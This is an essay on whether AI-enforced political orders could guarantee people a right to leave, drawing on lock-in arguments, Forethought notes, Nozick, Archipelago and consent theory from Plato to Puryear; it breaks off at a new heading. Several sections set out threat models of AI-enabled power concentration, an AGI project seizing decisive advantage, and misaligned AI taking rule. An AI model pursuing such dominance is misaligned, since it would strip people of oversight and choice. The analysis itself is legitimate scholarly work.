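# Guaranteed exit rights in political orders enforced by AI

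## What would a guaranteed right to leave promise?

An exit guarantee is a standing promise by the rulers of a political order that people or groups may leave, take resources with them and live undisturbed afterwards. States have made partial versions of this promise for centuries, mostly in emigration laws. Some writers now propose a much fuller version because they worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could let a single government, coalition or company enforce its rules for far longer than any state has lasted. If people inside such an order can neither overthrow it nor vote it away, leaving may be their only remedy.

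In an *AI-enforced order*, AI systems do most of the work of carrying out and defending the rules, so the order no longer depends on the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers. The *enforcer* is whoever holds decisive power in it, which could be a government, a coalition, a company or conceivably the AI system itself. Such an order need not be cruel or worldwide. A democracy could automate its army and police and still hold elections, and a small state could do the same even if none of its neighbours did.

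### Why rulers have needed people

Until now, a ruler who wanted to keep people in has needed guards to patrol the border, clerks to refuse passports and taxpayers to fund both, and any of these may stop cooperating. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has made this dependence a central theme in the study of uprisings. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) assembled data on all known major violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006 to test whether nonviolent campaigns are better at drawing away a regime's supporters. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), Chenoweth named loyalty shifts, especially among the security forces, as one of four things a successful nonviolent campaign needs. An interview with the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, gives the example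 of Serbia in 2000, where the security forces shifted their loyalty around the time that Slobodan Milošević claimed to have won the September election.

The evidence on what makes soldiers defect is weaker than the Serbian story suggests. *Disaggregating Defection*, a more recent study, describes it as limited and mixed, and finds that nonviolent campaigns raise the chance of only some kinds of disloyalty. Although it is uncertain which tactics cause defection, a regime staffed by people can lose them for any reason. An enforcer with a fully automated police force doesn't have to worry about whether its police will turn up.

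Present technology automates only part of enforcement. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI has dramatically cut the cost and labour of mass surveillance but did not originate authoritarian practices. A government still needs people to act on what surveillance reveals.

### The lock-in argument

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the fullest case that a political order could do without people and could last. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and lock-in as, roughly, an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is far less uncertain than before. The paper argues that somebody with AGI could build such an order, and that it could then pursue almost any set of values for millions of years and plausibly for trillions, but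 it does not claim that anybody will build one.

The first of the argument's three steps is to preserve a specification of the values. Writing does this badly because, for example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never saw. An institution with AGI could store whole minds that had learned the founders' values in detail and ask them about each new dilemma. Digital storage would protect those minds from decay, because the chance that random local damage corrupts most copies of a piece of data falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Computation is a little harder to protect, since a calculation of *w* steps needs on the order of *w* log *w* steps once it includes enough repetition to hold the error rate constant, but this is feasible even when *w* is enormous. Copies spread across the Earth would survive anything short of a worldwide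 catastrophe or deliberate destruction.

Next the institution must execute the specification, which requires AI systems that reliably pursue its goals. Making AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend is called the alignment problem, and it is unsolved. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a ruling institution would face an easier version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, and since the institution could forbid competitors, its own systems could be slow and expensive. A system that keeps learning may still drift from its original values. To guard against this, the institution could reset its systems to a tested state, start fresh copies for important decisions, give each copy the facts in a different order and compare their judgments. If it feared drift enough, it could even ban the kinds of philosophical inquiry that might cause it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard alignment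 as the least certain part of their case. They add that failure here would probably not return the world to normal politics, since misaligned AI systems might then rule it.

The remaining step is preventing disruption, which requires the largest assumption. There must be a *dominant institution*, one with uncontested military and economic superiority, a supply of reliably loyal AI systems and the aim of staying in power. Rebellions like Serbia's succeed because essential supporters join in or stand aside, and automation replaces those supporters. Rebellions against the will of the regime's supporters need rough parity of force to succeed, which a dominant institution's opponents would lack. The institution could also watch everybody. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that in 2022 about $10 an hour rented eight advanced chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power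 of a human brain. At that price, watching one person constantly would cost roughly $88,000 a year, and almost no country could afford that for its whole population. Their argument therefore depends on computation getting cheaper. Its price has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, so after ten years the annual cost per person would be between $300 and $15,000. They also expect AGI to make the world much richer, and they doubt that stability would require a watcher for every person.

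Their short list of what a dominant institution would have to prevent includes weapons of mass destruction, the growth of a rival power, and unauthorised departure into uninhabited parts of space. People who got away could build a civilisation strong enough to threaten the one they left. The one exception is that departure would probably be harmless if the institution already controlled all the accessible resources in space. This is a difficulty for an exit guarantee, because the enforcer can most safely let people leave when it already owns everywhere they could go.

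### Could one institution become dominant?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly take the dominant institution as given, and suggest that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers might set one up by agreement. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe a route that needs no such agreement in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The project that builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions the system follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to systems far beyond human ability, the project could gain what Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. It might automate nearly the whole economy, quickly raise an army and disarm every other power without bloodshed. The project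 would then be a de facto world government, and could choose whether to hand power back.

All this depends on an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI takes over research and sharply speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this could happen because AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's, while world research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI's share rivals the human one, a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that nobody can rule out an explosion fast, sustained and concentrated enough to put one project in charge. They think private companies are the least likely to reach that position because governments can seize them, and they note that rival countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making components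 to gain access to the technology.

The note is labelled work in progress, and its recommendations are tentative. They include a project run by several democracies and governing arrangements that expire after a fixed time. The version on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, supports the first with a toy calculation. If each leader has a 20% chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders would have to conspire, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the four leaders' temptations are independent, which seems generous, since the same crisis or prize could tempt them all at once. One reader objected that AGI leads to AI takeover whether or not it is aligned, and that a superintelligence built to protect human rule would itself be ruling. If that is right, any promise of a right to leave would come from the AI, even if it were issued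 in a government's name.

In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy as the institutions for the far future, Goldstein and Salib doubt that a dominant institution would arise. They point out that none ever has, by the definition the lock-in argument uses. They regard lock-in as a question about institutions more than about technology, and liberal democracies already guard against dominance through regular elections, separated powers and individual rights. They doubt that the many parties to such a system would agree to a permanent consolidation of power that the system exists to prevent. They also don't think AI would free a government from depending on its citizens. If citizens own the AI systems that produce the wealth, the government still needs them to pay taxes, and they could refuse or shut down production. The AI systems might have their own goals and bargain with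 the rulers. New weapons might be cheap enough to make ordinary people more dangerous to a state than they are now.

The historical point is the weakest of these. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had already answered it. A world government has been technologically possible for only a short time, so its absence so far is poor evidence about the future. The point about consent is better, but it applies mainly to dominance gained by agreement, and a project that outgrows every rival in a few months does not need their agreement. Goldstein and Salib can reply that courts and voters would restrain such a project from inside its own country, which is plausible if they have time to act. As for taxpayers, Goldstein and Salib themselves say that democratic politics might look extremely different depending on who owns the AI, and one of the cases they list, a single dominant AGI in government hands, comes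 close to an AI-enforced order by definition.

So the disagreement is largely about likelihood, and nobody has evidence that would settle it. The answer changes what an exit guarantee has to do. If there are several powers, people who leave one AI-enforced state may find another that will admit them, and perhaps one that will protect them. Under a single dominant institution, the enforcer controls both whether people can leave and the places they could go, so those who leave have little to rely on except the promise.

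### Four promises

A worthwhile guarantee includes four separate promises. First, the enforcer will not stop people at the border or punish them for asking to leave. Second, those who leave may take some part of the order's resources with them, called the *exit share*. Third, they will have a place where they can physically live and where no one else will turn them away. Fourth, the enforcer will leave them alone afterwards and will not send inspectors, tax demands or an army after them.

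Suppose that two thousand people want to leave an AI-enforced state and farm an uninhabited island, and that the state has promised all four things. If only permission fails, they have their equipment and the island is empty, but the automated border will not open. If only the share fails, they can leave and no one will ever trouble them, but they take only the clothes they are wearing and will be hungry by winter. Failure of the destination is easy to miss on paper, because the settlers are free to go with their full share and the enforcer intends to leave them in peace. However, it has claimed every habitable island, and no other state will let them land. Failure of the promise to leave them in peace takes longer to show. The settlers may farm the island and prosper for ten years before the enforcer decides that a prosperous settlement is a threat and sends drones.

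The enforcer has to provide permission, a share and a destination at about the time of departure, so leavers can check them before they give up what they have. But it has to keep its promise to leave them alone every day afterwards, when they have nothing left to bargain with. If the lock-in argument is right about the danger of people who get away, this is also the promise the enforcer has most reason to break. Forethought's note recommends something similar for countries outside the first AGI project. They would get major benefits from the technology and credible reassurance that the project will not later violate their sovereignty, because countries that expect to lose their independence might steal the AI model, cut corners on safety or launch a strike. But those countries already have land and governments, which the settlers on the dock lack.

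### One person or a whole community

The four promises also mean different things to a single emigrant and to a group. A person who leaves alone usually joins another society, so she needs a state that will admit her and enough property to start again. Her new country's laws and defences then cover her as they cover its other residents. A group that leaves to govern itself, a *departing community*, needs territory and has to supply its own courts, hospitals and defence. Some of what it needs, such as a power station, cannot be split into per-person shares and still work. The enforcer will also view a community differently, because a self-governing settlement with advanced AI might one day threaten a dominant power and a single emigrant would not.

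Group exit also raises the problem of who speaks for the group. If most of a town votes to leave, the guarantee has to provide for neighbours who voted against leaving, children who did not vote, and members who later change their minds. Individual exit raises this problem only within families.

An individual's right to leave does not guarantee a community's right to leave together, or vice versa. An enforcer could let two thousand people emigrate one at a time but forbid any ten of them to settle together. It could also sign a treaty with a departing community and honor it fully while the community's new leaders stop members from leaving.

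## Who has proposed such a guarantee?

The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known proposal, which gives both individuals and groups the right to leave. Most of his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends the minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. In the third part, Nozick asks whether such a state could inspire anybody. He thinks people differ too much for one kind of society to be best for all of them, so the best arrangement is a framework in which they can found, join and leave many kinds of communities.

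### Nozick's test

Nozick argues from a thought experiment. A person can imagine any world, with any inhabitants, and go to live in it. But each rational inhabitant can also imagine a world and leave for it, and so can the inhabitants of that world. Nozick calls a world that all of them are free to leave an "association", and a world that keeps some of them from leaving an "east-berlin". An association is stable if no member can imagine another that she would rather join and that would last even though its own members were free to leave.

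Suppose a man imagines an island where he is king and takes half of every harvest. His subjects can imagine the same island with the same harvests and no king, and they will go there. People will also leave any association where one member takes more from the others than he gives them. If a member contributes a great deal, other associations will offer her better terms. Nozick compares this to a competitive market, in which employers bid for a worker until she earns roughly what she adds. Nobody has to decide what terms are fair, because people leave when theirs are bad.

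All this works because anyone can leave easily and always has somewhere to go. Nozick knows that neither is true in real life. Real people cannot create the companions they want, and finding out about other communities takes time and money. Communities also interfere with each other, and some may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. The real framework therefore needs a central authority, again the minimal state, to keep the peace between communities and enforce the right to leave. A community may be as strict internally as its members will tolerate, and it can even be socialist if people volunteer to join.

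Nozick asks what people who leave a community may take with them, whether they owe it for an education it paid for on the understanding that they would stay, and whether they may leave to escape punishment. He doesn't answer these questions, and says only that the principles will be complicated. His theory of property puts a condition on taking natural resources, which might supply part of an answer to the first question, but he doesn't use it in his discussion of utopia to set a leaver's share.

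### Archipelago

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, makes the same point through a story and names Nozick as a forerunner. A wizard reveals an unknown group of islands and offers a free ship to anyone who can gather enough like-minded friends to start a self-sustaining colony. Conservatives set up colonies where only wholesome films may be shown, libertarians set up colonies without business regulation, and some people who want to lose weight set up one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. Each colony has a charter and admits people who agree with it.

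The wizard then sets up a central government called UniGov, which needs a good deal of power. The colonies pay for its army, which stops them from invading one another. UniGov also stops harms that spread from one colony to others, such as carbon emissions. Each colony decides how much outside information to let in, so nobody may bring televisions to an island that has given up technology.

UniGov's most important job is to protect people who want to leave. Anyone can go to the nearest UniGov embassy, ask for a ticket and fly out the next day for free. If anybody tries to stop a person from leaving or threatens that person's family, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Alexander recognizes that this does little for a child who has never heard of the embassy, or who believes that leaving would betray her parents. UniGov therefore regulates how communities bring up children and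 sends a teacher to every child. The teacher describes the other communities, starting with UniGov's own capital, which must admit anyone, and then offers the child a ship to leave on. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas describes a similar society in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), but he would accept far less interference.

Alexander describes the permission to leave much more fully than the exit share. Founders get a ship and emigrants get a ticket, but he doesn't say whether emigrants keep their savings or have any claim on the property of the island they leave. He imagines that some parents would move to an island with heavy taxes and excellent schools, then leave once their children had grown up, and that UniGov might charge them higher taxes in their new homes. The money could go to the old island, or to UniGov so that a lesbian who fled a Christian island would not have to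 support it. He also mentions taxing richer communities to help poorer ones, which would help a departing community some years after it had settled but not when it first left.

He expects free exit to restrain oppressors even if few people use it. For example, he thinks a factory owner will soon let workers form a union if they can fly to a communally owned factory at public expense. But later in the same essay he says that people rarely leave, which is a reason to doubt this. Americans can buy a passport cheaply, and many say they prefer the policies of Canada, which is next door, rich and mostly English-speaking, yet almost none of them move there. Few even change states for political reasons. Property, friends, family and jobs keep people where they are, so in his view those who do leave their countries are mostly refugees with nothing to lose and the very rich. He offers no migration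 figures for this, and Americans may also stay because they are fairly content, but in either case employers have little to fear if workers rarely leave.

### The argument over Archipelago

Alexander says Archipelago doesn't look like a practical solution, mainly because there are no empty islands. A LessWrong post, *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, goes further, arguing that nothing follows from it because a utopia has to apply to our world and this one depends on a wizard.

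One reader replied that no model transfers completely to the real world, but a good one picks out something important. Another said that Archipelago is a standard for judging decisions. This reader argued that if Texas or California seceded, the United States would become a little more like Archipelago, and that the essay gives a reason to think this would be good. The critic still objected that if dogs were seven feet tall, the law ought to make every owner train his dog, but we can't infer from this what the law should do about real dogs.

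The replies are right about the essay's purpose. The objection about the dogs works better against anyone who cites Archipelago in favour of a real exit guarantee, because the wizard supplies free land and an enforcer people can trust, which are the two hardest things to get.

The LessWrong post also predicts that the colonies would break up. Anyone who faced a quarrel or a punishment would sail off and start a new island, until most communities had one or two members. But it also says that a self-sustaining colony must be large, and that people would put up with oppression to stay near the goods they need. Either could happen, depending on what leavers receive. Small groups can break away over small disagreements if leavers get a generous share, but most people will stay and obey if leavers get nothing.

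Its best objection is to UniGov. Who would serve in the army, and who would command it? Who would choose the teachers and write what they teach? The islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say, and its authority seems to come from owning the army. None of the replies addresses this. Alexander describes the islanders as patriotic about the arrangement and admits that this is how things are in his fantasy. If AI enforced the order, neither mutiny nor elections could check UniGov's army, so it would matter even more who controls it.

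### A federation with AI representatives

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Max Ramsahoye (2026) asks whether Nozick's framework could survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence. He thinks this depends on how well communities preserve their own cultures and how easily people and ideas move between them. Distinct cultures with fairly open borders produce *metautopia*, a world of many good societies. If the borders close, each society becomes isolated. If the borders are open but the cultures are weak, one culture may spread until it replaces all the others.

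His guarantee would legally protect every individual's freedom to leave one community and enter another, and would include some mechanism for groups to found new communities if no existing one suited them. He thinks charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws, come closest to such a mechanism today. A democratic world federation would enforce the guarantee, perhaps with a parliament of AI systems, each built to represent one culture. The federation would normally stay out of a community's affairs, but could intervene without violence against a regime that trapped its own people.

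The right of entry improves on Archipelago, where every island except the capital may turn immigrants away, because it would solve the problem of settlers whom no state will admit. But it also takes away communities' power to choose their members, and a small monastery could hardly remain one if anyone could move in. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the article, calls a closely related difficulty the *symmetry problem*. A border that keeps hostile influences out tends to keep members in, and he regards it as an open question whether any defence can keep those influences out while leaving members free to go.

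AI creates a further danger that Nozick didn't have to consider. Ramsahoye suggests that a state might one day design its members' minds so that they never want to leave. Such a state could open its borders and pay for people's travel without losing anyone. It would even pass Nozick's test, because its members couldn't imagine an association they would prefer. So the test shows that people are where they want to be only if nobody has tampered with what they want.

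The online book Meaningness, in an unfinished page on Archipelago, says that the main ideological obstacle to agreeing on a federation like this is universalism, the belief that meanings must be the same for everyone everywhere. Universalists see other communities' ways of life as errors to correct. Ramsahoye argues that even a culture that wants to rule the world might accept a secure region of its own to avoid a war with its rivals, though he concedes that it might only be pretending to accept. His federation would therefore restrain expansionist cultures, and might exclude or even eliminate them if the means of spreading ideas by force or manipulation became stronger than the defences. A community that left and wanted to convert others would have no guarantee of being left alone.

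### An enforcer that goes along

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives a more detailed account of an AI enforcer, developing a suggestion that others had made in passing. It concerns the settlement of other stars. No central government could police settlements at that distance, because news of a conquest might take millions of years to arrive. So every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI system, called the nightwatchman after Nozick's minimal state.

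The nightwatchman would remain strong enough that nobody in the new colony could defeat it. It would enforce a short code: respect property rights, don't do anything that might destroy the universe, and don't create suffering on an astronomical scale. To do this, it might have to watch every large factory and inspect any new superintelligence. It would let further probes leave only if they carried a copy of it. Otherwise, the colonists could live under whatever government they liked.

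The nightwatchman would go with a departing community and protect it from its neighbours, so the community would remain under its enforcement. This might make a dominant institution more willing to let people go, since a colony with a nightwatchman could not easily grow into the rival that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expected such an institution to fear. The people inside the colony gain less, because the code as Forethought lists it contains no right to leave. A colony's rulers could therefore keep their subjects from going elsewhere without obviously breaking it.

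Forethought admits several drawbacks. A bug shared by all the nightwatchmen would endanger every settled star at once, but varying their designs would raise the chance that at least one was faulty. A bad code might last forever, although legitimate authorities could send updates, for example after a vote. Under the proposal, the nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, leaving the settlers wholly on their own.

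### Dividing the universe by what people value

Like proposals for exit rights, Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* aims to give incompatible ways of life their own places, but it doesn't propose a general right to leave. Nardo distinguishes *mundane* values, such as raising children or going to parties, from *exotic* ones, such as maximising the total happiness in the universe. People need only the Earth and its surroundings to satisfy mundane values, but need them soon, while exotic values can be satisfied in distant galaxies billions of years from now. Both kinds of values could therefore be satisfied almost completely.

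A small calculation shows why they might strike this bargain. Suppose all the nearby resources are worth 100 points to mundane values and all the distant ones are worth 1, and the reverse is true for exotic values. If each side gets half of everything, each scores 50.5 points. If the mundane side gets everything nearby and the exotic side gets the rest, each scores 100. The second division is the outcome under two standard theories of fair bargaining, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

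Nardo nevertheless gives the outcome only about a 5% chance. It requires that resources go to whoever values them most (75%), that both kinds of values have comparable influence when the division happens (50%), that their holders still want different things by then (45%) and that the division lasts (30%). Nardo acknowledges that these are rough guesses.

The universe would then have ten levels, starting with a version of present life without extreme poverty or factory farms and ending with matter arranged for purposes that no human may understand. Information would not flow inwards, so people on the inner levels would not know that the outer ones existed, since knowing might make their own lives feel trivial. Nardo recognises that this is unfair to them, as they would be worse off by most measures. The remedy is *uplifting*, which would let people move to a higher level when they died, if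 they would want to on reflection. Alternatively, the system could copy a person during her life and send the copy.

This is almost the reverse of Archipelago, where UniGov makes every child learn about the other islands. Someone on an inner level cannot ask to leave for a place she has never heard of, so somebody else has to judge what she would want, which may be kind but doesn't give her a right to leave that she can claim herself.

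A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* raised a problem for any scheme that separates people. One person may think wild nature is full of horrible suffering and should not exist, while another thinks a world managed by AI would be torture. Separating them doesn't resolve the conflict, because each objects to what the other would do afterward. Nardo replied that people who object to wild nature typically care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. Nardo had no good answer for exotic values that do concern Earth, such as a wish that no suffering exist there, but thought them rare. The objection matters because a promise to leave people alone is easiest to keep when those who stay behind don't mind what the leavers do.

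### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who enforces it | Permission | Exit share | Destination | Being left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | A minimal state | Yes, for persons and groups | He asks the question and leaves it open | A community that will admit them, or a new one | The state protects communities from one another |
| Alexander's Archipelago | UniGov | Yes, for persons and groups | A ticket or a ship, and perhaps a higher tax | The capital, a willing island or an uninhabited one | UniGov's army protects them, but UniGov taxes them and regulates child-rearing |
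| Ramsahoye's metautopia | A democratic world federation, perhaps with AI representatives | Yes, with a right of entry elsewhere | No amount given | Existing communities, or new ones by a mechanism still to be designed | Yes, unless they trap members or try to take over other cultures |
| Forethought's nightwatchmen | A superintelligent AI system on every probe | For colonists who take the nightwatchman along | No amount given | Other star systems | Protection from neighbours, under permanent or very long surveillance |
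| *Stratified Utopia* | Undecided: it might be a market, a treaty, an autocrat or an AI system | No general right; uplifting at death, or by copying | No personal share | A higher level | Barriers keep the outer levels from interfering with the inner ones |

None of the five proposals settles all four promises. The most obvious gap is the exit share. Only Alexander promises a group of founders any resource, a ship, and he doesn't say what it carries. Most of the proposals assume the destination is empty land or space, which wouldn't help settlers who have to leave an AI-enforced state on a crowded planet.

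*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies an enforcement problem in liberal visions generally, including most of these proposals. They rely on the right to leave to stop anyone from imposing a way of life on others, but something has to enforce that right against parties that may be vastly more capable than the people leaving. The survey contrasts this with visions in which AI makes everyone so rich that they gain more from cooperation than from conflict. Those visions explain, correctly or not, why the strong would behave, while the liberal ones rely on courts, treaties and constitutions without explaining what would enforce them.

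Whatever enforces the right must be able to overrule every community, so nobody can leave its jurisdiction. The survey doesn't treat this as a fatal objection, because ordinary liberalism already accepts a state with the same role. But citizens of an ordinary state can usually move to another. Under UniGov or a nightwatchman they would have no other state to move to, and the enforcer's good behaviour would have to come from how people built it. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

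## Does staying count as consent if leaving is allowed?

A ruler who lets people leave can tell those who remain that they chose to stay, and so agreed to obey. Philosophers have argued since Plato over whether this follows. If it does, an exit guarantee would give unhappy people a way out and also make everyone who stays a consenting member, so an enforcer that had never held an election could still claim to rule by agreement.

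### The Laws of Athens

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is in prison, condemned to death by an Athenian court, and his friend Crito wants to help him escape. Socrates imagines the Laws of Athens arguing against it. They say that any Athenian who has grown up, seen how the city works and disliked it may take his goods and go wherever he pleases. Anyone who stays after seeing how the city works has made an implied contract to obey the Laws or convince them that they are wrong. Socrates had seventy years to decide whether to leave. He hardly ever left the city except on military service, he had his children there, and at his trial he could have proposed banishment as his penalty.

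The Laws also compare themselves to parents and remind Socrates that they educated him, but they could have said this even if Athens had forbidden him to leave. Only the argument from contract depends on his freedom to leave. It requires that the citizen be an adult who knows the city, can keep his property if he leaves, and has somewhere else to go, such as Sparta or Crete. It also requires that nobody has hurried, forced or deceived him. These conditions come close to the permission, share and destination of an exit guarantee. By staying, though, Socrates supposedly agreed to severe terms, including dying under a sentence he thinks unjust.

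### Lodgers, landowners and members

John Locke needed the argument more than Plato did. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he held that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can make them anyone's subjects, yet few people ever expressly consent to a government. He answered that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory, whether by owning an estate, lodging for a week or walking along the highway, tacitly consents to its laws and must obey them for as long as that use continues.

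For Locke, a lodger's obligation ends when he moves on, but a landowner's lasts as long as he keeps the land, because whoever first joined the commonwealth submitted his land to it along with himself, and every later owner takes the land on that condition. A father cannot promise his son's obedience, but the son cannot ordinarily inherit the farm without accepting its government. To end his obligation, an owner has to sell the land or give it away. He may then join another commonwealth, or found one with others on land that nobody possesses. He can't take the farm out of the state, so Locke's argument doesn't support a town that wants to leave with its territory.

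Locke also denies that living quietly under a government makes anyone a member of it. A foreigner may live under a government and owe it obedience all his life without becoming a member. Only an express promise makes him one, although an earlier passage seems to treat an heir who takes his father's land as a member too. Anyone who makes the promise can never leave unless the government collapses or formally ends his membership. This makes Locke difficult to cite in support of an exit guarantee. He leaves people free to go only if they never made the promise, so an enforcer could keep its whole population by getting each person to swear an oath.

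Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, offers a milder reading, in which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, and evidence can overturn it. A resident could then stay in a country and still show that she had never agreed to its government. She would need a recognised way to register her objection, which might matter more to her than the right to leave.

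### Hume's ship

In *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume thought it absurd to infer consent from staying. He argued that a peasant doesn't freely choose to stay if he speaks only his own language, knows nothing of life abroad and spends his small wages as he earns them. Hume thought we might as well say that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep, and would drown if he jumped off, freely accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard.

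A generous exit guarantee could address both of Hume's cases. It could provide the peasant with language lessons and his fare, and the man on the ship with a boat, supplies and somewhere to land. Hume's objection that people lack the means to leave therefore supports a larger guarantee as much as it counts against consent.

Money does not resolve some of Hume's other examples. He imagines a usurper who drives out the lawful prince and garrisons the country so well that for ten or twelve years nobody rebels or even murmurs. The people hate him but keep quiet because they have to, so their silence is not a sign of consent. An AI-enforced order could routinely produce this kind of silence. This is a problem for *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy* (Cíbik 2022), which defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent instead of as residence. When an enforcer watches everyone, the absence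 of dissent is evidence of consent only if people can dissent safely.

Hume also argued that people who think they were born owing allegiance can't be consenting, because they don't believe their allegiance depends on their choice. He thought the truest tacit consent was that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. An exit guarantee could bring natives closer to the foreigner's position if it ensured that they knew about other places before deciding whether to stay.

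### Simmons's five conditions

A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), turned objections like Hume's into a test. He accepts that people can consent tacitly, as when a chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will move from Thursday to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. But consent has to be intentional, knowing and voluntary, and Simmons thinks silence expresses it only under five conditions. Residence in an ordinary state meets none of them well.

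1. People must know that the situation calls for their consent. The board members know this, but nobody tells most residents that staying will count as an answer.
2. They must have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do it. States announce no such period, and few residents would guess that emigrating is the way to say no.
3. They must know when the period ends. The chairman moves on to the next item, whereas a resident's chance to emigrate has no obvious closing date.
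4. Objecting must be reasonably easy. Silence would mean nothing if board members could object only by turning a back handspring, and emigrating is harder than that for most people.
5. Objecting must not cost them too much. Simmons thinks silence would also mean nothing if they could object only by resigning and forfeiting their company benefits. Emigrants usually give up a job, a home and the company of most people they know.

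An enforcer could meet the first three conditions at little expense. It could write to every citizen at eighteen, explain that anyone still there at twenty-one accepts its rules, and list the ways to leave. Meeting the last two conditions would require land and money. IAPSS's *Tacit Consent Individual Will and Political Obligation* notes that these are the two Simmons thinks important for understanding why residence isn't consent. *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* concludes that people meet the requirements for tacit consent only in unusual cases, which an exit guarantee would be intended to make common.

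In *Consent by Residence* (2019), Stephen Puryear thinks that most residents of liberal democracies already consent, and that they can do so without intending to. He once saw a sign at a port terminal in Barbados stating that anyone who entered consented to a search. He went in only because he wanted to see Bridgetown, but he had plainly consented to one. Similarly, if a host announces that guests who stay past ten agree to help pay for the cleaning, a guest who heard this and then lost track of time still owes the money. Puryear also thinks residents can consent without realising it, as long as they should realise it. Travellers understand that they submit to the laws of any country they enter, and it is a small step to see that the same is true of staying in their own.

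That step is larger than Puryear allows. A traveller or a hostage can know that rules will be enforced against them without having agreed to anything. His other examples have a more serious weakness, because the port authority and the host already have a right to set terms for people on their premises. If a stranger walked into the party and announced the same charge, the guests could stay until midnight and owe him nothing. The residents' consent was supposed to establish whether a state has this kind of right over its whole territory, so the argument can't assume it. An enforcer that came to power through a sudden technological lead looks more like the stranger than the host.

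### Enough to leave with

In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), the philosopher Michael Otsuka argues that residence can count as binding consent if people have enough resources to make leaving a real choice. How much is enough is a question about the exit share, but the principle at least answers the peasant's complaint, because he could now afford the fare to leave.

Otsuka also has a test for when a choice is voluntary, which Puryear borrows. A woman who climbs a tree to escape a flood acts under duress, because she likes being in the tree only more than drowning. A resident who finds her country "positively attractive in absolute terms" stays voluntarily, even if every alternative is dreadful. Both philosophers draw on Locke's example of a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. He stays willingly because he is glad to be there, although he could not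 leave.

If that is right, a person can consent behind a locked door. One reason to guarantee exit anyway is that nobody outside can tell the man who is glad of the company from a man who has given up trying to get out. If the door opens and both have the means to leave, the second man will go. Those means help people who want to get out, and they also make it reasonable to believe that the others want to stay.

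Even when people are free to leave, they may stay because they want to live in the place, not because they accept its government. Puryear guesses that fewer than 10% of people in the United States would rather leave but can't, though he offers no survey. He claims only that the rest remain willingly, not that they willingly accept the state's authority. He says many stay because they are attached to people and places, or from inertia. An enforcer that controls someone's home town can therefore keep her as a resident because her family lives there, even if she doesn't accept its authority.

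### When the enforcer controls the choice

The guarantee meets Hume's objection best when leavers can reach somewhere that the enforcer does not rule. Hume remarked that if a group left to settle an uninhabited region, their prince would soon claim them as his subjects even there. Puryear quotes a later work in which Simmons complains that even now nobody can avoid living in some state or other, and that all states make much the same core demands. If one enforcer controlled every habitable place, people who left one place would still be under its rule in the next. Contented residents might still be there voluntarily by Otsuka's test, but discontented residents would have no way to show that they were there involuntarily. Simmons also thinks that consent is especially unlikely to bind people when others have removed their options in order to get it. This objection would apply to an enforcer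 that claimed islands it had no use for so that nobody could settle them.

An enforcer that shapes what people want raises a harder problem, because generous terms do not solve it. Puryear agrees that a man brainwashed into liking his locked room does not stay there voluntarily. In his view, staying is involuntary when manipulation bypasses or overrides a person's reason, so that she no longer responds properly to reasons for leaving. He argues that national anthems and pledges of allegiance fall well short of that, but concedes that oppressive dictatorships might not. Staying in Ramsahoye's imagined state, which designs its members' minds so that they never want to leave, would clearly be involuntary by this standard. The case would be much harder to judge if AI tutors had taught every child since infancy and told them nothing false. In either case, the fact that nobody crossed an open border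 would be poor evidence of consent.

The enforcer may also set the terms of departure. Suppose that 400 of a town's 1,000 residents would leave if they could take tools and a year's food, but only 20 would leave with nothing. If the enforcer stops letting people take these supplies, the number who stay rises from 600 to 980, though nobody likes its rule any better. Charging people to leave would have the same effect. So the enforcer can't set the terms alone and then count those who stay as willing members. Simmons's company directors would be in the same position if the chairman could decide, before each vote, what a director would lose by resigning.

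### Obligation, or a weaker complaint

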